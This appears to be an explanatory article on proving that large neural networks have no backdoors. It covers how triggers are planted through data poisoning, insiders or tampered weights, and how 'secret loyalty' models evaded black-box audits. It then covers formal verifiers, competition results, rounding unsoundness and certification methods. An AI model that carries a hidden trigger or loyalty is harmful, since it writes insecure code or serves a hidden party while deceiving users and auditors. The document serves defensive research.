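# Verifying that a large neural network has no backdoor: formal proof, testing and lifecycle control

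## What a backdoor is and what proving its absence would mean

A backdoor in a neural network is behaviour that someone has deliberately hidden in the network and that appears only when the input contains a particular signal, called the trigger. Without the trigger, the network behaves as its users expect, so ordinary use doesn't reveal the backdoor. The term comes from conventional computing, where a typical backdoor is a fixed password that a manufacturer has built into a device without telling the buyer. An analyst can look for such a password by reading the program. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, have no comparable program text to read, because their behaviour comes from billions of numbers that no person wrote. This raises the question of whether anyone can prove that a large model has no backdoor and, if nobody can, what weaker assurance is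 possible.

### Weights, tokens, triggers and payloads

A neural network is a long calculation that takes in numbers, multiplies and adds them through many layers, and outputs other numbers. The weights are the stored numbers it multiplies by. During training, a program feeds the network a very large number of examples, measures how far each output is from the desired one, and adjusts the weights slightly to shrink the gap.

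A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. A program then picks one, adds it to the sequence, and repeats the process. The context window is the largest number of tokens the model can take in at once.

Suppose a company uses a coding assistant that has a backdoor. The assistant writes sound code unless a request contains the phrase "Alder Street release", in which case it leaves out the check that stops strangers from reading the customer database. The phrase is the trigger, which activates the backdoor, and the insecure code is the payload, meaning what the model does once triggered. Programmers who never type the phrase won't see the payload, and even those who do may not notice it, because the code still runs.

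*Backdoors*, Thomas and Francillon's study of conventional systems, adds two more parts to the anatomy: an input source, through which the trigger arrives, and a privileged state, which the attacker gains. In the example, these are the programmer's request and access to the database. A backdoor needs all four parts to work.

### Who could plant one, and what an examiner can see

The hidden phrase could have entered the assistant at several points, and Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a report on threats to government AI, go through most of them:

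- An outsider can publish poisoned text or code where the developer's data collectors will pick it up. About 250 documents can be enough, according to research that Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, cite. The outsider cannot control whether the material survives filtering.
- An insider can reach the private data of the later training stages, and can study the filters first.
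- The developer itself may be the culprit. Banerjee and Aarne single out executives, who can often override security controls and may influence the internal review that ought to catch them.
- A redistributor, or an intruder in the storage system, can swap the finished weights for a compromised set. Anyone able to alter stored weights can even add a backdoor without retraining, as Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, reported, quoting a Microsoft researcher's view that no scan can prove a model safe beyond doubt.

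The evidence we can use depends on which of these people we suspect. A developer's training records are much less useful when we suspect the developer than when we suspect an outsider.

Examiners also differ in what they can see. With black-box access, they can only send the model inputs and read its outputs. With white-box access, they can also read the weights and the internal activations, which are the intermediate numbers the network computes to produce an output. Training data and records are further evidence that neither kind of access includes. *Secret loyalties in government AI* describes an exercise in which researchers planted a hidden goal in a model and asked auditors to find it. The auditors with the weights and training data found the goal, but the team that had only black-box access, as most outside auditors do, did not.

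### The claim in symbols

To prove that the coding assistant has no backdoor, someone first has to write down what that means. A natural version is:

> for every x in X and every t in T: f(x ⊕ t) ∈ A(x)

Here f is the model with its weights frozen, and X is a set of ordinary inputs, such as every coding request of up to 2,000 tokens. T is the set of triggers considered, such as every phrase of up to five tokens, and x ⊕ t is the request x with the phrase t inserted by a stated rule. A(x) is the set of acceptable answers to x. If the program picks tokens at random, f(x ⊕ t) is a probability distribution over answers, so the claim must limit the probability of an unacceptable one.

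A proof of this claim covers only what is in the sets. If the attacker's phrase has six tokens, or the real trigger is a date, a proof about five-token phrases would be correct but would miss the backdoor. If X contained every input the model can accept, T would be redundant, because X would already include every request with a trigger in it. Verifiers keep the two separate because a small, well-described T can make a proof feasible.

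Researchers often settle for a weaker claim. Pham and Sun (2022), in *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks*, work with image classifiers, where the trigger is a small stamp that replaces some of the pixels. They define a trigger's success rate as the share of test images that the network assigns to the attacker's chosen label once the stamp is on them. Absence then means that no stamp of a given size reaches a success rate of at least θ:

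> for every t in T: Pr[f(x ⊕ t) = target label] < θ

Pham and Sun set θ to 0.9 in their worked example. A stamp that fools the network on half of all images would make the first claim false but not this one. They also assume that the attacker puts the same stamp in the same place on every image, and they exclude general triggers that vary with the input.

Proving such a claim means giving an argument that covers every case in the stated sets. Testing means running the model on some of those cases. A single bad output refutes the claim, but good outputs don't rule out a bad one on an untried case. Detecting means judging whether a given model has a backdoor from signs such as unusual weights or outputs that flip too easily. Detectors miss some backdoors and flag some clean models, and catching every backdoor in a test collection doesn't prove that a detector will be right about the next model.

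### Finite, but far beyond enumeration

A method of proof is sound if it never declares a false claim proved, and complete if, given enough time, it settles every question. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) asked when an automatic method can be both. They studied the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in a form that classifies text rather than writing it. The method has to decide whether any input makes the network output 1. If 1 stands for misbehaviour, a "no" from a sound method proves that no input causes it.

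For idealised transformers with inputs of unlimited length, no algorithm can correctly decide in every case whether a bad input exists. This result does not apply to real systems, because an algorithm exists once the input length is limited or the arithmetic uses a fixed number of bits, though it may be very slow. With a length limit, the problem is NP-complete or NEXPTIME-complete, depending on how the limit is written. If it is NP-complete, a bad input can be confirmed quickly once found, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. If it is NEXPTIME-complete, no method can be fast in every case. Both results concern the hardest networks in a class, and a particular network may be easier.

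The simplest verification algorithm checks every possible input. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) points out that a language model's possible inputs can all be listed, because its vocabulary and context window are limited. For a toy model with two tokens and a context window of three, the paper gives the complete behaviour in a table with 14 rows. It estimates that the equivalent table for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would have about 10⁹⁶³² entries, compared with about 5 × 10¹¹ tokens in the model's training data.

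Searching only for short triggers helps less than one might hope. The figures below assume a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a million queries a second.

| Trigger length (tokens) | Possible triggers | Time to try each once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁵ | 0.1 seconds |
| 2 | 10¹⁰ | about 3 hours |
| 3 | 10¹⁵ | about 32 years |
| 4 | 10²⁰ | about 3 million years |
| 5 | 10²⁵ | about 300 billion years |

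These times assume one query per trigger. A phrase may trigger the backdoor only in requests about databases, so a careful examiner would try each phrase in many different requests. With a thousand requests per phrase, the 32 years would become 32,000.

A proof can cover every case without checking each one, as when we prove that n(n + 1) is even for every whole number n. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a stated property on every input in a stated set. The hope is to do this similarly, by reasoning about huge blocks of inputs at once.

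### What counts as acceptable

The search also needs a definition of A(x). This is easy for a network that reads handwritten digits, because each image has a correct label, but for free text it is itself a research problem. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) separates specification, which defines a system's purpose, from verification, which assesses whether the system works as specified. Verification takes the specification as given, so it cannot correct a bad one.

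CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) illustrates the difficulty with tests that are close to the running example. The security company gave 50 coding tasks to DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model. It combined each task with 121 variations in the description of whom the code was for and ran every combination five times. This produced 30,250 answers, too many for people to grade, so a second language model scored each one for vulnerability. On 85 answers that a human had also scored, this judge identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy. That is good enough for a survey, but the judge would be a weak basis for a specification. If A(x) means "the judge approves", a flawless proof shows only that the judge would approve, including in all the cases where it is wrong.

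The specification also can't simply demand secure code, because a model can fail that demand without any trigger. DeepSeek-R1 produced vulnerable code in 19% of cases with no special phrase present. Requiring only that inserting t not make the code any worse is also inadequate, because some phrases should change the answer. For example, a request that ends with "skip the login, this is a classroom demo" should yield code without a login. Somebody would then have to separate legitimate changes from illegitimate ones, which raises the problem of defining A(x) again.

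### Flaws that nobody planted

Even with a perfect definition of "acceptable", the claim would usually be false for an honestly trained model. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) examined 56 downloaded image, text and other models that no attacker was known to have tampered with. They found 315 fixed changes to the input that reliably caused errors, with at least one in every model. For example, adding the word "tomatoes" to film reviews flipped one model's classification between positive and negative on 90% of test samples. Tao and colleagues trace such weaknesses mainly to the make-up of the training data. Pham and Sun also generated working triggers for some supposedly benign networks.

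Tao and colleagues call these "natural backdoors" and argue that their origin doesn't matter, since an attacker can exploit them just as well as planted ones. The argument has some merit. On this view, the broad claim would be a reasonable target for small classifiers, because retraining removed the weaknesses they studied and reduced accuracy by less than 2%. No comparable result exists or appears near for a model that writes free text, which has a far larger space of inputs and outputs.

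The origin of a weakness matters to anyone who wants to know whether an attacker holds a secret key to it. Anyone can potentially find and exploit a natural weakness, but *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) describes backdoors that only the holder of a secret key can use, in models that look exactly like honestly trained ones.

A learned feature counts as a backdoor only if someone planted it, and the network's behaviour is poor evidence of that. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) pasted hats onto some of the cat photographs in a training set, after which adding a hat to a picture of something else pushed the classifier towards "cat". In the same standard image collection, without any tampering, a small tennis ball pushes a classifier towards "tennis ball". Both are features that the network has learned, although the first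 is an attack and the second a quirk of the data. The researchers conclude that detecting backdoors is "ill-defined" without assumptions about the data or the attack.

CrowdStrike's main result shows the same ambiguity in a language model. When CrowdStrike added to the prompt that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the share of answers with severe vulnerabilities rose from 19% to 27.2%. From the outside, this looks like a weak version of the "Alder Street" backdoor. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to do this. It suspects that training the model to follow the Chinese state's political line taught it negative associations with certain words, and that these associations affected its code.

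Thomas and Francillon include intent in their definition of a backdoor. They require an analyst who has found a trigger and a payload to show also that the implementer intended them to be part of the system, for example from the source code's change history. A model's weights contain no such history. Two developers could in principle arrive at identical weights, one by accident and the other by design, and examining the weights could not show which developer had planted a backdoor. A proof could in principle establish that no trigger in T causes harm, because that is a claim about a mathematical function, although it is usually false when T is broad. The claim that nobody planted a backdoor is about the past, and the evidence for it lies largely outside the model.

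### Secret loyalties

The "Alder Street" backdoor ties one signal to one response. A secret loyalty, which is a hidden disposition to serve a particular person or group, may need no fixed trigger. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* defines it as requiring that someone intentionally caused the model to advance a specific actor's interests, and that the people who use or audit the model are unaware of this. Some loyalties activate only on a single password, while others keep the model constantly watching for opportunities. They also vary in how much they leave to the model's judgement. A coding assistant with a broad loyalty to one software supplier would have no trigger phrase. It might recommend that supplier a little too often, write slightly weaker code for the supplier's rivals, and work well the rest of the time.

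Lamerton and Roger built models between these extremes. The models encouraged users towards extreme acts in favour of one politician, but only when a user had already shown extreme views that would help that politician. This condition is a kind of situation, which users can express in many different wordings. The behaviour appeared in about 70% of the conversations that met the condition and in at most 2.5% of similar ones that did not. Auditors using five standard black-box techniques never found it unless they already knew which politician to ask about.

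The formal claim fits such a model badly. The trigger is now a property of the whole conversation, so a list of phrases T misses it. A(x) is a bigger problem, because each answer, such as recommending a supplier, may be acceptable on its own. The fault shows up only when one compares the answers to many requests x with the answers to the same requests under another company's name. A specification would have to constrain pairs of inputs and the rates of different outputs, which is much harder to state than the requirement that code contain no security hole.

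Intent is also hard to determine from the outside. In July 2025, xAI's model Grok 4 turned out to consult Elon Musk's stated views before answering some political questions. According to *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, xAI called this unintended and attributed it to the model's knowledge of its own origins. If that is right, the behavior was an ordinary flaw. But the transcripts could have been the same if someone at the company had secretly arranged it, which would have made it a secret loyalty.

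## How neural network verifiers work and how large a network they can handle

Researchers already have programs for formal verification, called verifiers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 of them. The best ones all compute bounds on what the network can output and, where those bounds are too loose, split the problem into cases.

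### From a question to an answer

In the competition, a verifier is given two files. One contains the network's layers and weights, and the other describes a counterexample, a permitted input whose output breaks the property. For a photograph of a cat, the description might be "an image in which every pixel is within 1/255 of its value in the photograph and some other label scores higher than 'cat'". If no image fits the description, the property holds.

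Most verifiers begin with a quick attack, which starts from a few permitted inputs and repeatedly changes them slightly to bring the network's output closer to violating the property being checked. If the attack finds a counterexample, the property does not hold, and anyone can confirm this by running the network on that input.

If the attack fails, the verifier uses bound propagation. It takes the range of each input number, computes the lowest and highest values each neuron in the first layer could have, and uses those ranges to do the same for the next layer, continuing until it reaches the output. The final range contains every output the network can produce, but it may be wider than the true range. If even the worst value in it is acceptable, the property is proved. If not, either a bad output exists or the computed range is too wide, and bound propagation alone cannot determine which.

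The verifier then divides the problem into smaller cases and computes tighter bounds for each, a procedure called branch and bound. It stops when it has proved every case, found a counterexample, or run out of time. A timeout is not evidence for or against the property being checked.

### An example with two neurons

Many of the networks in this field use a simple operation called ReLU, which leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into 0. Consider a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and the output

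> y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

Suppose a verifier must prove that y never exceeds 1.5. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so the first ReLU gives a value between 0 and 1. The same holds for the second, so y is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property, because the calculation treats the two neurons as independent, although they can never both be positive.

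Splitting on the sign of x₁ − x₂ solves the problem. If x₁ is at least as large as x₂, the second neuron outputs 0, so y = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1. If x₁ is smaller, the first neuron outputs 0, so y = x₂ − x₁, which is also at most 1. The two cases cover every permitted input, so y never exceeds 1.

Better bounds can make the split unnecessary. Instead of a pair of numbers for each neuron, linear bound propagation keeps a formula that still contains the inputs. When z is between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line (z + 1)/2. Replacing both ReLUs by their lines gives

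> y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 = 1

The inputs cancel, and the verifier reaches the exact maximum in one step. Some slack remains elsewhere. When x₁ equals x₂, for example, the formula still allows an output of 1, although the true output is 0. In a deep network, each layer adds to the slack from earlier layers, so the verifier still has to split the problem on hard questions.

### Why the cases multiply

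The verifier needs to split a ReLU neuron into two cases only if the neuron's input could be either positive or negative. Otherwise the neuron always passes its input through or always outputs 0, and the verifier can treat it exactly. With n undecided neurons there are up to 2ⁿ cases, so twenty can give about a million and fifty about 10¹⁵. Each case is easy on its own, because fixing all the signs turns the network into a linear formula.

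The count is an upper limit. Some combinations cannot occur, such as both neurons in the example being positive. The verifier can also settle a large group of cases at once if a single bound proves the property after only a few of the signs are fixed.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues, who introduced the verifier Reluplex in 2017, proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. The problem is hard in the worst case because ReLU networks can encode logic puzzles. Such a puzzle asks for true or false values that satisfy a list of conditions, such as "a or c is true, or b is false". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the neuron ReLU(b − a − c) outputs 1 when this condition fails and 0 when it holds. Other neurons can rule out in-between inputs such as 0.5. An input that violates no condition then exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network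 could therefore quickly determine whether any such puzzle has a solution, and no known method can do that.

Like the hardness results for transformers, this one concerns the worst case, and particular networks can be much easier. One benchmark in the competition has 100 logic puzzles encoded in this way, with up to 100 variables each, and four tools solved them all. Another benchmark uses networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each has 300 ReLU neurons, which allows up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. Early attempts to verify them took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 questions within a limit of 116 seconds per question.

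Two networks that compute the same function can also differ in how hard they are to verify. The competition includes a program, ReluSplitter, that makes a network harder to verify by rewriting it so that more of its neurons are undecided but its outputs stay the same. Developers can make verification easier by training a network to have tight bounds, but this lowers its accuracy. One image classifier trained like this labelled 84% of test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won in 2026, could prove the label stable for 66% when each pixel could change by 2/255. For a network trained to withstand changes of 8/255, the figures were 57% and 35%. Even on networks built to be verified, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 questions, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per question.

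### What the 2026 competition measured

The organisers of VNN-COMP ran every tool on rented cloud machines of equal cost, most of them with one graphics processor. Whoever proposed a benchmark set the time limit for each question, and the limits for a whole benchmark were normally supposed to total no more than six hours. A correct proof or counterexample earned 10 points, a timeout or "unknown" earned none, and a wrong answer lost 150 points, which discourages guessing.

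α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, or 94%, with one wrong answer. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that tries an attack and then bound propagation without any splitting, found 544 proofs against the winner's 1,982. Part of that difference comes from hardware, because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor, but it gives a rough idea of how much the more elaborate methods add.

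One of the two benchmarks that matter most for large language models uses VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014 with 138 million parameters (the weights and other numbers set by training). Each of the benchmark's 18 properties states that the label stays the same when certain inputs change, ranging from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values. α,β-CROWN proved all 18, taking between 9 and 26 seconds for each of 15 properties and about 18 minutes for each of the other three. Vibecheck, the runner-up, proved 16.

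The second benchmark contains two vision transformers, which apply the design behind language models to images. They have two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters. Each of the 200 questions is whether the label of one small photograph can change when every pixel may shift by up to 1/255. α,β-CROWN proved that it cannot in 123 cases and Vibecheck did so in 111, and each left the rest open. The benchmark's designers had removed the images that basic bounds could handle, so these results cover only harder cases. Even so, the tools did worse on these tiny transformers than on a conventional network about 1,800 times larger.

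A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions, in about a second each, and received full points because no other tool produced a counterexample. This result needs independent checking, because ACT settled 49 of 200 questions on a benchmark of ordinary image networks, where α,β-CROWN settled 160, and received ten penalties for wrong answers elsewhere. The transformer benchmark's designers also warn that it may fail to expose unsound verifiers, because they filtered out most images with known counterexamples.

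The ACT case points to a general weakness in the scoring. The organisers usually don't know the right answer, so they can penalise a false proof only if some tool finds a counterexample. One benchmark, SoundnessBench, addresses this by hiding counterexamples where standard attacks are unlikely to find them, which makes it the competition's most similar benchmark to a backdoor search. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 45 of the 60 questions, Vibecheck for 39 and PyRAT, a French verifier, for 7. PyRAT left the others open rather than claiming false proofs, as a sound tool should.

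*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) gives the previous year's results, which allow a rough comparison. The table shows how many questions α,β-CROWN settled by proof or counterexample.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Questions | Settled in 2025 | Settled in 2026 | Open in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 | 186 | 186 | 0 |
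| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 125 | 123 | 77 |
| CIFAR-100 image networks | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 129 | 160 | 40 |
| Tiny ImageNet image network | 3.6 million | 200 | 175 | 177 | 23 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 18 | 0 |

The winner clearly improved on one set of image networks and made no progress on transformers, but the comparison between years is inexact because the questions were not always identical. In 2025, for example, one of the 18 VGG-16 answers was a counterexample, and in 2026 none was.

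But building a verifier has become much easier. Two researchers at Stony Brook University created Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool. It scored close to α,β-CROWN and gave no wrong answers. If AI can speed up the search for new verification methods as well as programming, one year of flat results is weak evidence about the next few years.

### The distance to a frontier language model

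Developers of the most capable language models generally don't publish the models' sizes. GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters in 96 layers, about 1,300 times as many parameters as VGG-16 and more than two million times as many as the transformers in the competition. Parameter counts are only a rough guide to how hard a network is to verify, because the number of undecided neurons matters more. If the permitted inputs barely differ, most neurons in even a large network may be decided from the start. But depth makes verification harder, because slack accumulates from layer to layer, and the larger transformer in the benchmark has only three layers, compared with GPT-3's 96.

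Attention, the operation that lets a transformer combine information from different tokens, creates a separate difficulty. It computes a score for each token, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted average. With two tokens, the weight on the first is

> e^s₁ / (e^s₁ + e^s₂)

where s₁ and s₂ are the scores. Suppose that both scores lie between −1 and 1. Then the top of the fraction is between 0.37 and 2.72 and the bottom is between 0.74 and 5.44. Simple interval bounds combine the largest top with the smallest bottom and conclude that the weight could be 3.69, although no weight can exceed 1 and the true maximum here is 0.88.

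Practical verifiers use tighter formulas, but they cannot remove the problem by splitting on signs as they do with ReLU, which has two straight pieces and becomes exact after one split. Attention is curved everywhere and also multiplies quantities that all depend on the input, so a verifier has to cut the ranges into smaller and smaller pieces and still approximate within each one. The benchmark's designers made their transformers shallow and narrow for this reason. They also replaced standard layer normalisation, which divides by a quantity computed from the input, with a version that is easier to verify.

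A faster verifier would still prove a different property from the absence of a backdoor. Most of the image benchmarks concern small neighbourhoods of particular inputs. A change of 1/255 is one step on the usual brightness scale, so a proof for changes of that size shows that no nearly identical picture receives a different label. It does not cover other photographs or larger changes to the same one. Inserting "Alder Street release" into a coding request is not a small change in this sense, so a proof about the neighbourhood of the original request would not cover it.

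In the competition's language benchmark, a separate language model first converts each sentence into 30 numbers. The benchmark's designers then draw the smallest box around the numbers for a sentence and a collection of its rewordings. The verifier must determine whether a small classifier with 128 hidden neurons gives the same label throughout the box. α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 cases, proving that the label stays the same in 418 and finding a counterexample in 662. The proofs cover only the classifier, not the language model that produced the numbers, and they don't apply to a new rewording whose numbers fall outside the box.

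Verifiers can cover an entire input space when a network has few inputs. In one benchmark, verifiers must determine whether a safety property holds in every state of a simulated control system, and three tools solved all 12 problems. Those networks have two to six inputs and at most about 4,000 parameters. For a backdoor, the property would have to cover many different requests combined with many possible triggers, on a very large network. Researchers who build verifiers specifically for backdoors, or for the outputs of language models, use many of the same methods and look for narrower properties that those methods can handle.

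### Exact proofs and rounded arithmetic

A verifier's proof may apply to a slightly different network from the one in use. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, whereas computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each step. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) gives an example in double precision, a common 64-bit format. The exact value of 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ is 1, but a computer working from left to right gets 0 because the format has no room for the final digit of 2⁵³ + 1. If the computer subtracts 2⁵³ from 2⁵³ first and then adds 1, it gets 1.

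A network's output can therefore depend on the order of its additions, which varies with hardware and software. Language models often run in shorter number formats, which round more coarsely. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, 256 + 1 rounds to 256.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that floating-point rounding errors make verifiers unsound in practice. They found inputs to a trained network that contradicted a complete verifier's claims. They also constructed networks for which another verifier gave wrong results. The second finding matters more for backdoors, because whoever supplies a malicious model also chooses its weights and could choose them to cause such errors deliberately.

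The competition has run into the same problem. In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues found that replaying a counterexample on different hardware could change the output enough to invalidate it. They published two sets of results, one with no tolerance for such discrepancies and one with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. On the CIFAR-100 networks, the verifier NNV came first under the strict rule with 190 proofs. Under the tolerant rule, 19 of those proofs counted as wrong and NNV came last. α,β-CROWN had also received credit for 29 counterexamples on the same 200 questions under the strict rule, so on at least 19 questions both a proof and a counterexample must have earned points. Rounding may not explain all of these conflicts, because NNV also has a statistical mode that offers only probabilistic guarantees.

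For 2026, the organisers fixed one software environment for checking counterexamples and stopped tolerating inputs outside the permitted range. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the answer in borderline cases still depends on how the network is run. They would eventually like every verifier to output a proof that a separate program can check. At present, a counterexample can be checked by running the network on it, but accepting a "proved" result usually means trusting the verifier.

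A verifier can account for rounding by including the largest possible rounding error in its bounds, and PyRAT's developers say that theirs does this on ordinary processors. This widens the bounds, so some properties can no longer be proved. It also helps if the result is well within the limit. In the two-neuron example, the exact maximum is 1 and the limit is 1.5, so the conclusion holds despite any rounding error below 0.5. For a large model, someone would have to establish the largest possible rounding error for every operation, in the number format and on the hardware that the deployed model uses.

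## Certificates that a network has no backdoor of a stated kind

Most properties in the verification competition concern one input and its near neighbours, but a backdoor trigger has to work on many inputs. This can make verification easier, because proving that one image is immune to every stamp of a given size also proves that no such stamp works on all images. A few researchers have used this and other ideas to produce certificates about backdoors, which are guarantees that hold under listed conditions. Nearly all of these certificates concern small image classifiers.

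### Proofs on random samples of images

Pham and Sun start with a finished network, a stamp size, a target label and a success rate θ. Their program draws K test images at random and tries to prove that no stamp makes the network give all K the target label. For each position of the stamp, it lets the covered pixels take any value, keeps the rest of the image fixed and propagates bounds to the output. A position is safe if the bounds rule out the target label for at least one image. Otherwise, a solver looks for a single stamp pattern that could give all K images the target label. The sample is safe if the program rules out every position.

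Probability theory connects these samples to the success rate. A stamp that works on a share θ of all images works on K random ones with a probability of at least θᴷ. If such a stamp exists, the probability that a random sample is safe is therefore at most

> 1 − θᴷ

The value of 1 − θᴷ is 1 − 0.59 = 0.41 when θ = 0.9 and K = 5. If such a stamp exists, the probability that n samples are all safe is at most (1 − θᴷ)ⁿ, which is about 0.005 for six samples. Six safe samples would therefore be good evidence that no such stamp exists.

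Pham and Sun use a more cautious test, which tolerates some unsettled samples and has error rates of 1%. For target label 0 on a network with three hidden layers of ten neurons, it stopped after 95 samples. The test cannot stop sooner than that, so all 95 must have been safe. The hardest label, 2, took 188 samples.

By the theorem, the program returns "safe" only if there is sufficient evidence, subject to those error rates, of "no backdoor attack with a success rate at least θ" for the given stamp size and target label. The result is statistical, although it rests on a proof for each safe sample.

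The experiments used stamps of 3 × 3 pixels and 51 networks that classify handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image collection. Most of the networks had three to five hidden layers of 10 to 50 neurons, and the widest had three layers of 1,024. Pham and Sun ran the full sampling procedure on only six. In the best setting, it certified three networks for all ten labels and a fourth for nine. The average time per label ranged from 32 minutes to almost eight hours. The largest of these four networks had five layers of 50 neurons, and another network of that size but with a different activation function reached the ten-hour limit in every setting.

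A broader experiment covered all 51 networks and settled 455 of 510 combinations of network and target label. But it used one fixed set of up to 100 images per combination and showed only that no stamp works on all the images in that set. A stamp could still work on all but one.

Pham and Sun also trained 45 networks with a deliberate backdoor, which worked in 33 of them. Their program reconstructed the trigger in all 33, in 50 seconds on average. The main obstacle is scaling up, because the time needed to compute the bounds grows with the cube of the widest layer's width, so layers ten times as wide could take a thousand times as long.

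### From a small network to a larger one

In *VPN*, Sun, Usman and colleagues (2022) use a counting argument instead of sampling. They call a network poisoned if a single stamp, in the same position on every image, makes the network assign one target label to all but k of the test images. Such a stamp fails on only k test images, so it must work on at least one of any k + 1. If a verifier proves that each of k + 1 test images is immune to every stamp, the network is not poisoned in this sense.

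VPN uses standard verifiers. For each image, position and label, the verifier searches for pixel values at that position that make the network output that label. If it finds some, VPN tests them on the other images. If they fail there, VPN excludes that exact combination of values and runs the verifier again.

The counting argument is sound, but when a search runs out of time, the published algorithm treats the image as if no trigger had been found. A "poisoning free" answer is therefore a proof only if every search finished. Many searches may not finish, because excluding one combination of pixel values leaves very many others that are almost identical.

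Sun and colleagues report experiments in which VPN found triggers, but no network that it proved free of poisoning. On two poisoned digit networks, with ten layers of 10 or 20 neurons each, its triggers worked on about 95% to 97% of images. It also found a trigger in the clean version of each network, and these worked on 57% and 68% of images.

When a network is too large for the verifiers, VPN searches a small network trained on the same data for a trigger, which is then tried on the larger one. Triggers from small digit-recognition networks worked on 40% to 81% of images in two larger networks, one with 746,138 parameters. For traffic signs, VPN took 85 minutes to find a trigger that worked on just over 30% of images in the smaller network and 60% in the larger.

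Anyone can check whether a trigger found in the smaller network transfers by running the larger one, but finding no trigger in the smaller network doesn't show that the larger one has none. The larger network may have learned a trigger that the smaller one could not. An attacker could also have altered the larger network's weights directly, leaving no trace in the training data for the smaller network to learn. Sun and colleagues' clean networks illustrate the problem, because the trigger from the simpler ones failed on more complex ones trained on the same data. They suggest that a theory of transferability could establish when the absence of a trigger carries over, but they don't derive any such conditions.

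### A detector with a guarantee

*CBD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) presents a detector and proves which backdoors it is sure to catch. The detector takes one image from each class, adds random noise to it 1,024 times and records the share of answers that each label receives. It averages each label's share over all classes and uses the largest average as the network's score. In a clean network with ten classes, each label should receive about a tenth of the answers. A backdoor raises the target label's share because the noise pushes many images into the region associated with the trigger.

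To set the alarm threshold, the examiner trains up to 100 clean networks on a small clean dataset and scores them too. Using conformal prediction, the examiner then raises the alarm if the suspect network scores higher than about 95% of the clean networks. The examiner can also discard some of the highest clean scores as outliers, which lowers the threshold.

The theorem guarantees an alarm if

> Δ < σ(Φ⁻¹(1 − s) − Φ⁻¹(1 − π))

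Here Δ is the size of the largest change the trigger makes to any sampled image, σ is the strength of the noise and s is the alarm threshold. The trigger's robustness, π, is the lowest share of a triggered image's noisy copies that still get the target label. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function. With σ = 1 and s = 0.5, the detector is guaranteed to catch triggers of size up to 1.28 if π = 0.9, but only up to 0.25 if π = 0.6. If the detector raises no alarm, that rules out small, robust triggers but not large or fragile ones.

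Xiang and colleagues tested 50 backdoors on each of four image datasets. The triggers were random patterns of size up to 0.75, and each backdoor worked at least 90% of the time. "Certified" means the theorem guaranteed detection.

| Dataset | Detected | Certified | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 100% | 98% | 0% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 100% | 84% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 (objects and animals) | 98% | 98% | 6% |
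| TinyImageNet (varied photographs) | 72% | 40% | 10% |

These are the best results over a range of settings, and an examiner would have to choose the settings in advance. When Xiang and colleagues fixed the noise level beforehand and used a common square stamp as the trigger, the guarantee covered far fewer backdoors. When they discarded the top fifth of clean scores, the certified rates were 15% for traffic signs, 65% for house numbers and 25% for CIFAR-10, and the detector wrongly flagged 25% of clean CIFAR-10 networks. When they discarded no scores, it flagged no clean networks, but the certified rates fell to 5%, 45% and 5%.

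The guarantee holds even if the attacker controlled the whole training process. However, it covers only backdoors with one trigger and one target label, and the detector misses subtle triggers that vary from image to image.

### Training that limits the effect of poison

Randomized smoothing protects a classifier during training instead of examining it afterwards. The developer makes many copies of the training data, adds random noise to each, trains a network on each copy and decides every answer by a majority vote of the networks. If the noise is strong compared with the attacker's changes, the noisy data look much the same with or without those changes, so the attacker cannot overturn a large majority.

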